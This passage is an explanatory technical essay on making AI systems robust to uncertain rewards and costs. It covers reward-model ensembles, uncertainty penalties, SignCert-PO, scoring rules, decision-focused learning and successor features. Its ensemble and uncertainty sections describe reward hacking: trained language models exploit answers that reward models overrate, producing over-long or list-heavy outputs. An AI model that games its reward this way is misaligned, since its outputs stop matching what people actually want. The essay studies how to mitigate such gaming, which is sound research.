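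Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that can replace machine parts at a fairly predictable cost or leave them to age. Leaving them is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They sampled 2,000 cost models. The policy that was best on average never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved the worst 1 per cent of cases for a small loss in average return.

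In a second test, an agent saw one demonstration of a person walking on white squares and avoiding red ones. The most cautious policy took a shortcut across a red square, because in many of the worst cases the white squares had high costs too. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. As with minimax regret, subtracting a baseline reduced the influence of costs that are hard to avoid.

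Javed and colleagues extended the method to problems too large for a linear program. Their algorithm scores each batch of behaviour under every reward function, finds $\sigma$ by trying each of the resulting returns, and gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the agent is doing badly. They taught a simulated robot to pick up litter inside a white area, using only three comparisons between demonstrations. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up litter, and a robot trained on it collected 1.6 pieces per run. The cautious robot collected 8.4 and almost never left the area. These figures are for the best value of $\lambda$, 0.8. Values near zero sometimes made training unstable, and in one navigation task $\lambda=0$ gave worse returns than $\lambda=0.2$ both on average and in the tail. Replacing conditional value at risk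 with the entropic rule gave similar results.

### Ensembles in language-model training

Developers of language models usually combine the reward models' scores for each answer, instead of comparing the returns of whole policies. This is convenient because the combined score can be used like any other reward, but it misses the benefit of hedging. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. Taking the minimum gives both answers a score of 0, yet an agent that picks between them with equal probability scores 1 on average under either model.

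The models also need a common zero. Developers normally train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which determine only the differences in score. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the other models did, it would always supply the minimum, and the other models would have no effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

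In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against flawed rewards in language-model training. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward and had it label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

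They first used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell under the mean rule as the number of answers grew, but not under the two cautious rules.

The eventual fall in true reward was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance rule. The agent trained on the mean had apparently learned to give answers that some of the models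 overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when used to choose the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time.

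An ensemble therefore benefits from members with different pretraining. In a Reddit summarisation task, a larger reward model compared each method's chosen summaries with those of the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models that shared their pretraining and 90 per cent for five that did not. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, while the minimum generally did worse than the others.

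The two studies may have reached different conclusions about the mean because Coste and colleagues chose from up to 12,500 answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64. A larger pool gives the agent more chances to find an answer that one model badly overrates.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three final layers and found that it performed about as well as three full models. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has its own small set of adjustable weights throughout the network than when the members differ only in the final layer. Other researchers average the parameters of several models to make one. If the models differ only in a linear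 final layer, the merged model's score is exactly the mean of their scores, so merging is no more cautious than averaging the scores.

### Errors that every model shares

Suppose each model's error on an answer is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance $\tau^2$, and an independent part of its own, with variance $\nu^2$. The error in the average of $K$ models then has variance

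$$\tau^2+\frac{\nu^2}{K}$$

If the two parts are equally large, five models reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50 per cent. Disagreement among the models reveals only the independent part.

Cautious rules also fail to correct the error that all the models share. Adding the same number to every model's score adds that number to the minimum, the entropic score, the conditional value at risk and the mean minus variance, just as it does to the mean. If all the models overrate an answer by 5 points, that shared error raises the combined score by 5 points under any of these rules. A cautious rule removes the reward for answers that only some models overrate, but the agent can still exploit answers that all of them overrate.

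Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors, in which the individual models in an ensemble rewarded the same change even when their pretraining differed. About 8 per cent of answers in their helpfulness data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly half. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

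Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same rater biases and tend to extrapolate them in the same direction. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and five models learn to add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. Their disagreement grows with length, but the lowest of the five scores still rises without limit. If the slopes are evenly spaced, subtracting half the variance from the mean score stops rewarding extra length only at 5,000 additional characters. None of the models has learned that a summary can be too long, because the data contained few summaries that were. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data.

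An ensemble is therefore a narrow uncertainty set, because it contains only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. If none of the raters knows about the noise outside the hospital, a thousand reward models trained on their ratings will all omit it. A KL penalty can still limit the damage, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether the models disagree about it.

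Shared errors can also distort the evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. When they replaced it with a general language model that had not learned from that data, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### Newer ways of using uncertainty

Several recent methods use uncertainty to decide how strongly to train on each answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its score across reward models, so that the agent stays closest to its earlier behaviour where the models disagree most. Using ten reward models trained on identical data, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one. With the ordinary penalty, 29 per cent of runs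 ended below the original model's true reward, compared with 5 per cent with the new penalty. The new penalty therefore made training more reliable, without a statistically significant change in the average true reward.

They also tested the method with single language models that gave each answer a range of scores instead of one number. The risk fell in all six tests, from 36 to 7 per cent in one and from 48 to 41 per cent in another. But in these tests they defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range and drew the training reward at random from within it, so the tests excluded systematic errors.

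The method could make shared errors worse. Making an answer 1,000 times as likely adds about 6.9 to the penalty if the variance of its score is 1, but only 0.07 if the variance is 0.01. If all the reward models overrate the same kind of answer and the variance is low, the penalty does little to stop the agent from favoring such answers. The theory behind the method excludes this case by assuming that the errors average zero and are independent from one answer to the next.

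*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* discounts rewards when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when simulated human raters do. It reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The paper explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the expected error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. A widely shared mistake breaks this assumption because the error is large where disagreement is small.

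A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one to predict a range for each score, then use separate data to adjust the ranges until they contain the true score about 90 per cent of the time. They compared several methods on three datasets, testing each method's predictions on the half of the answers for which it estimated the least uncertainty. On the hardest dataset, their method explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. They left the effect on a trained language model to future work. The 90 per cent guarantee applies only to answers that resemble the data used for the adjustment, and training tends to move a language model away from such answers.

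Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much a reward model would have to change before it reversed its verdict on an answer. Like GRPO, their algorithm, SignCert-PO, reinforces answers that score above their group's average and discourages the rest. The score is $w^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of features that the reward model computes and $w$ gives their weights in its final layer. Answer $j$ therefore differs from the average by $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. A change of length $\varepsilon$ in $w$ can alter $A_j$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that can reverse its sign is

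$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each $A_j$ by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives its value under the least favourable change to the weights. Suppose one answer scores 2 points above average with features 10 units from the average, and another scores 1 point above average with features 2 units away. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, their advantages become −1 and 0.4. The algorithm discourages the higher-scoring answer because its score depends too much on the exact weights.

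Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with training on one reward model and with an ensemble of three that used the variance rule. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

| Task and language model | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
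| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on every summarising task. It did better on following instructions, but only because training on a single reward model made the language models worse than they were at the start, while training on the ensemble left them about the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, since Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total size equal. For the smallest language model, however, using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help.

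SignCert-PO did best in most of these tests, although another method reached 78.3 per cent on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that scored best with the judge, which a designer without access to the true reward could not do.

SignCert-PO probably also handles shared errors poorly. It compares each answer with others from the same language model, so if all the answers in a group become too long together, none of them stands out. A reward model that strongly favours length would also need a large change before its preference reversed. The algorithm still depends on a KL penalty to keep the language model near its earlier behaviour. When Ono and colleagues reduced that penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the true reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

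## Leaving costs to be set after training

Ensembles, penalties and worst-case methods all fix the agent's behavior before anyone knows the true costs. But some costs become clear only later, such as the price of fuel on the day, and others differ from one user to the next. In either case, a designer can train a system to predict the outcomes of its actions and apply the costs only when it makes a decision.

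### A threshold for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for pneumonia. Treating a healthy patient costs $c_{FP}$ (a false positive), and failing to treat a sick one costs $c_{FN}$ (a false negative). If the probability of pneumonia is $q$, treatment has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_{FP}$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $q\,c_{FN}$. Treatment is therefore cheaper when

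$$q>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability is above 1 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases, so changing the costs doesn't require retraining.

A small error in the costs also does little harm. Only their ratio affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1 and write $c$ for the cost of a false positive and $1-c$ for the cost of a false negative. The threshold is then $c$, and the expected cost of treatment is $c-q$ more than that of no treatment. If the correct threshold is 10 per cent and a doctor uses 12, the doctor makes the wrong choice only for patients whose $q$ is between the two, and each wrong choice adds at most 0.02 to the expected cost.

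Some classifiers give only a yes or a no. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, warn that choosing the best one for a single assumed set of costs is brittle. They plot the share of real cases each classifier catches against its false-alarm rate. As with the polytope of occupancy measures, a classifier can be best for some set of costs only if it lies on the outer edge of the plot, so their system keeps those classifiers and chooses among them once the costs are known. Suppose healthy patients outnumber sick ones by five to one. If a missed case and a false alarm cost the same, a more sensitive classifier is worth using only if it catches at least 5 percentage points more of the real cases for each extra point in the false-alarm rate. If a missed case costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, 0.2 points is enough.

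### Averaging over every threshold

A designer who doesn't know $c$ can train a forecaster on its average cost over all values from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the forecast, so that the doctor treats when $p$ is above $c$. If the patient has pneumonia, the doctor makes a mistake whenever $c$ is above $p$, at a cost of $1-c$. If the patient is healthy, the doctor makes a mistake whenever $c$ is below $p$, at a cost of $c$. The averages are

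$$\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2}$$

This is half the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) obtains the full Brier score by doubling both costs. If the true probability is $q$, the slope of the expected score is $p-q$. The expected score is therefore lowest at $p=q$, so the best forecast is the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

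Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) introduced a method that includes all of them as special cases, along with all simple choices between two actions. A weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ turns the first integral into $-\log p$, the log loss commonly used to train classifiers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that this weight puts more emphasis on rare decisions with serious consequences. If a patient with a forecast of 1 per cent has pneumonia, lowering the forecast to 0.1 per cent raises half the Brier score only from 0.490 to 0.499, but raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9. A doctor whose threshold is 0.5 per cent needs a forecaster that can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk.

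A designer who has a rough idea of the costs can put most of the weight on the likely thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task, using weights proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. The score remains proper because every range of thresholds keeps some weight.

If an agent never learns which cost model is true, averaging over cost models is the same as planning for their mean. Averaging is more useful here because the doctor learns $c$ before deciding. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 30 per cent and $c$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A doctor who must make the same choice for every $c$ should never treat, which gives an average cost of 0.15. A doctor who knows $c$ should treat when it is below 0.3, which reduces the average cost to 0.105.

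With exact probabilities, the doctor could make the best decision for any costs, but real forecasters are imperfect, and their forecasts may work better for some costs than for others. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) studies omnipredictors, which are forecasters designed to limit this problem. For every loss function in a broad class, decisions based on an omnipredictor's forecasts are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen benchmark set.

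### Whether to include the costs in training

The obvious alternative is to penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily during training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that this would lead to the same decisions if learning were perfect. With weights $w_1$ on sick patients and $w_0$ on healthy ones, the output that minimises the weighted log loss is

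$$s(q)=\frac{w_1\,q}{w_1\,q+w_0\,(1-q)}$$

This is above one half exactly when $q$ is above $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$, which is the correct threshold if the weights match the costs.

In practice the two methods give different results. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained some image classifiers with a weight of 99 on one class and others without weights, then converted the outputs of the unweighted ones with the formula above. The table gives the weighted loss for both methods, averaged over five runs, although only the first method used that loss in training.

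| Class with the higher weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (photograph) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

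Applying the weights afterwards was better every time, but the effect on the final yes-or-no decisions was smaller. The classifiers' score for these decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by how the weights affect what a classifier learns. At a weight of 99, the best output is 92 per cent for a patient whose true probability is 10 per cent, and 99 per cent for one whose true probability is 50 per cent. Because these outputs are so close, training does little to teach the classifier to tell such patients apart.

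Gans turns this explanation into a general theorem. In the model, training balances a lower loss against the difficulty of learning. If weighting reduces the benefit of every finer distinction, the learned probabilities move closer to the average. Suppose unweighted training divides patients into two equal groups, with probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent, while weighted training produces groups at 25 and 35 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, a doctor using the unweighted system treats the group at 50 per cent and has an average cost of 0.13. A doctor using the weighted system treats nobody and has an average cost of 0.18. Adjusting the threshold later cannot recover the lost distinction. Since better information never hurts somebody who uses it optimally, Gans concludes that unweighted training is at least as good for every set of costs.

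The theorem's main condition is strict, since for the weighted log loss it holds only if neither weight is above 1. By Gans's formula, weights of 1.98 and 0.02 reduce the incentive to distinguish between cases with probabilities near 50 per cent to about 4 per cent of its usual strength, but increase it by 80 per cent near 0.1 per cent. Weighting could therefore help a classifier learn about very rare events. The theorem also assumes that one system's forecasts are more informative overall than the other's, which excludes cases where each is better at different distinctions. The experiments cover only two kinds of image task, but they are probably a better reason than the theorem to leave the weights out.

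The case for including costs in training is that people often use probabilities badly. Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident and well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. If using a forecast takes effort in proportion to the information in it, users are better off with a less informative forecast when the effort saved is worth more than the information lost. But a designer can often save users the same effort by training without weights and then displaying a recommendation, such as "treat", instead of a probability. Gans's argument for weighted training applies only when nobody can simplify the output in this way.

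Gans extends the analysis to language models that developers train against a reward model. This training improves the answers if the reward model is accurate and users' priorities never change, but it can make the model less flexible if priorities vary. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. A model strongly optimized for weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness will nearly always give the first answer. For a user with the opposite weights, that answer has a total score of 0.48, while the second has 0.75. A system that picked the best answer after learning the user's weights would do better.

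However, Gans's comparison assumes that this system can search every possible answer without using any compute. If the original model produces the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, the system needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of finding it.

### Predictions trained for one set of costs

Many systems feed a prediction into an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route. The usual approach is to make the prediction as accurate as possible. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that takes the later decision into account during training. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) explain in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* that accuracy alone is a poor guide, because even a large error in the predicted costs of a linear program causes no regret if it leaves the best decision unchanged.

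A system may learn only what matters under the costs used in training. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An agent can move along either of two axes, by 1.5 units per step on the first and 5 on the second, but its model of the world allows only one step size for both. The training reward depends only on the first axis, so decision-focused learning settles on 1.5. The rewards used after training also depend on the second axis, where going beyond 13 incurs a large penalty. From position 10 on that axis, the agent expects to reach 11.5 but lands on 15.

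Their robust method chooses the model of the world, with parameters $\theta$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[J_{w}(\pi_{\theta,w})\big]+\lambda\,J_{w_0}(\pi_{\theta,w_0})$$

Here $w$ is a possible weighting of the rewards, $w_0$ is the weighting used in training, and $\pi_{\theta,w}$ is the policy the agent plans for $w$ using the model. $J_w$ is that policy's return in the real environment. The average doesn't reduce to planning for the mean weights, because the agent makes a new plan for each $w$.

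Each cell in the table gives the return under the training reward, followed by the average return over a range of weights.

| Task | Accurate prediction | Decision-focused | Robust decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 50.0; 224.8 | 51.0; −11.0 | 50.0; 225.2 |
| Cancer treatment | −12.2; −11.7 | 12.4; 8.0 | 11.0; 10.1 |
| Driving up a hill | −140.5; −155.4 | −144.8; −158.3 | −140.6; −144.0 |

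The robust method had the best average in all three tasks, but on the two-axis task it barely beat the model trained for accuracy. In the hill task, the decision-focused model had the lowest return even under the reward it was trained to maximise, so its training evidently didn't find the best model. The tests used the same range of weights as the robust method's training, so they don't show how the methods perform outside that range.

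A later version of the paper, *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, reports a more practical benefit in the cancer simulator. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust method's plans shrank tumours by about 35 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary decision-focused method. The robust model predicted drug concentrations much less accurately than the model trained for accuracy, with a typical error of 1.70 instead of 0.14. It overestimated concentrations late in treatment, which usefully made the planner less likely to give more of the drug. A doctor could use such a model to choose doses but should not rely on it to explain how the drug behaves.

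Sharma and colleagues note that users must specify the range of weights in advance and that the computation grows with the number of separate rewards.

### Policies with adjustable weights

In a longer task, an agent can prepare for new costs by learning how much of each cost its policies incur. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as $\phi\cdot w$, where $\phi$ lists features such as hours and wear, and $w$ gives their weights. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$:

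$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Because return is linear in the costs, the long-run value of the action is $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$, so the agent can evaluate an old policy under new weights without further experience.

The agent stores several policies, each trained for different weights. When it receives new weights, it chooses the action

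$$\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the successor features are exact, this method does at least as well as every stored policy. It can do better, because the agent may follow one policy for part of the task and another for the rest. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) notes that the result is a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

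In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose values changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had learned during training how its movements affected each of them, which made this a fairly easy test of new weights.

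For weights $w$ that the agent has not trained on, its regret in total discounted return is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

where $w_j$ are the weights used in training, $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. Without $\epsilon$, this is the earlier bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$, because the change in weights alters each reward by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$. The guarantee is therefore no stronger than for reusing the policy with the nearest weights.

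The agent can do badly if no stored policy covers what follows a new choice. Suppose the courier has stored only the policy for route A, and route C requires two turnings. The courier judges the first turning by assuming it will then follow the stored policy, which would return it to A, adding an hour and saving no wear. It therefore never takes that turning, however high the weight on wear. At $w=1.2$, it takes route A, which totals 11.2 hours with weighted wear included, when route C would total 10.

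Storing more policies helps, but the number needed to cover the possible weights grows quickly with the number of weights. With ten values for each weight, two weights require 100 policies and six require a million. Large new weights also magnify errors in the successor features. If the agent underestimates the expected number of crashes by 0.01, its value estimate is off by 0.1 points when the cost of a crash is 10, and by 10 points when it is 1,000.

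A designer can instead train one neural network that receives the weights as an input and learns the values for all sets of weights together. This avoids storing a separate policy for each set, but how well it works for weights not used in training depends on how the network generalises.

Both approaches let users change the weights but not the list of features. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that all tasks share the same features and transition probabilities. If the courier's only features are hours and wear, a user who learns about the noise outside the hospital has no noise weight to raise.
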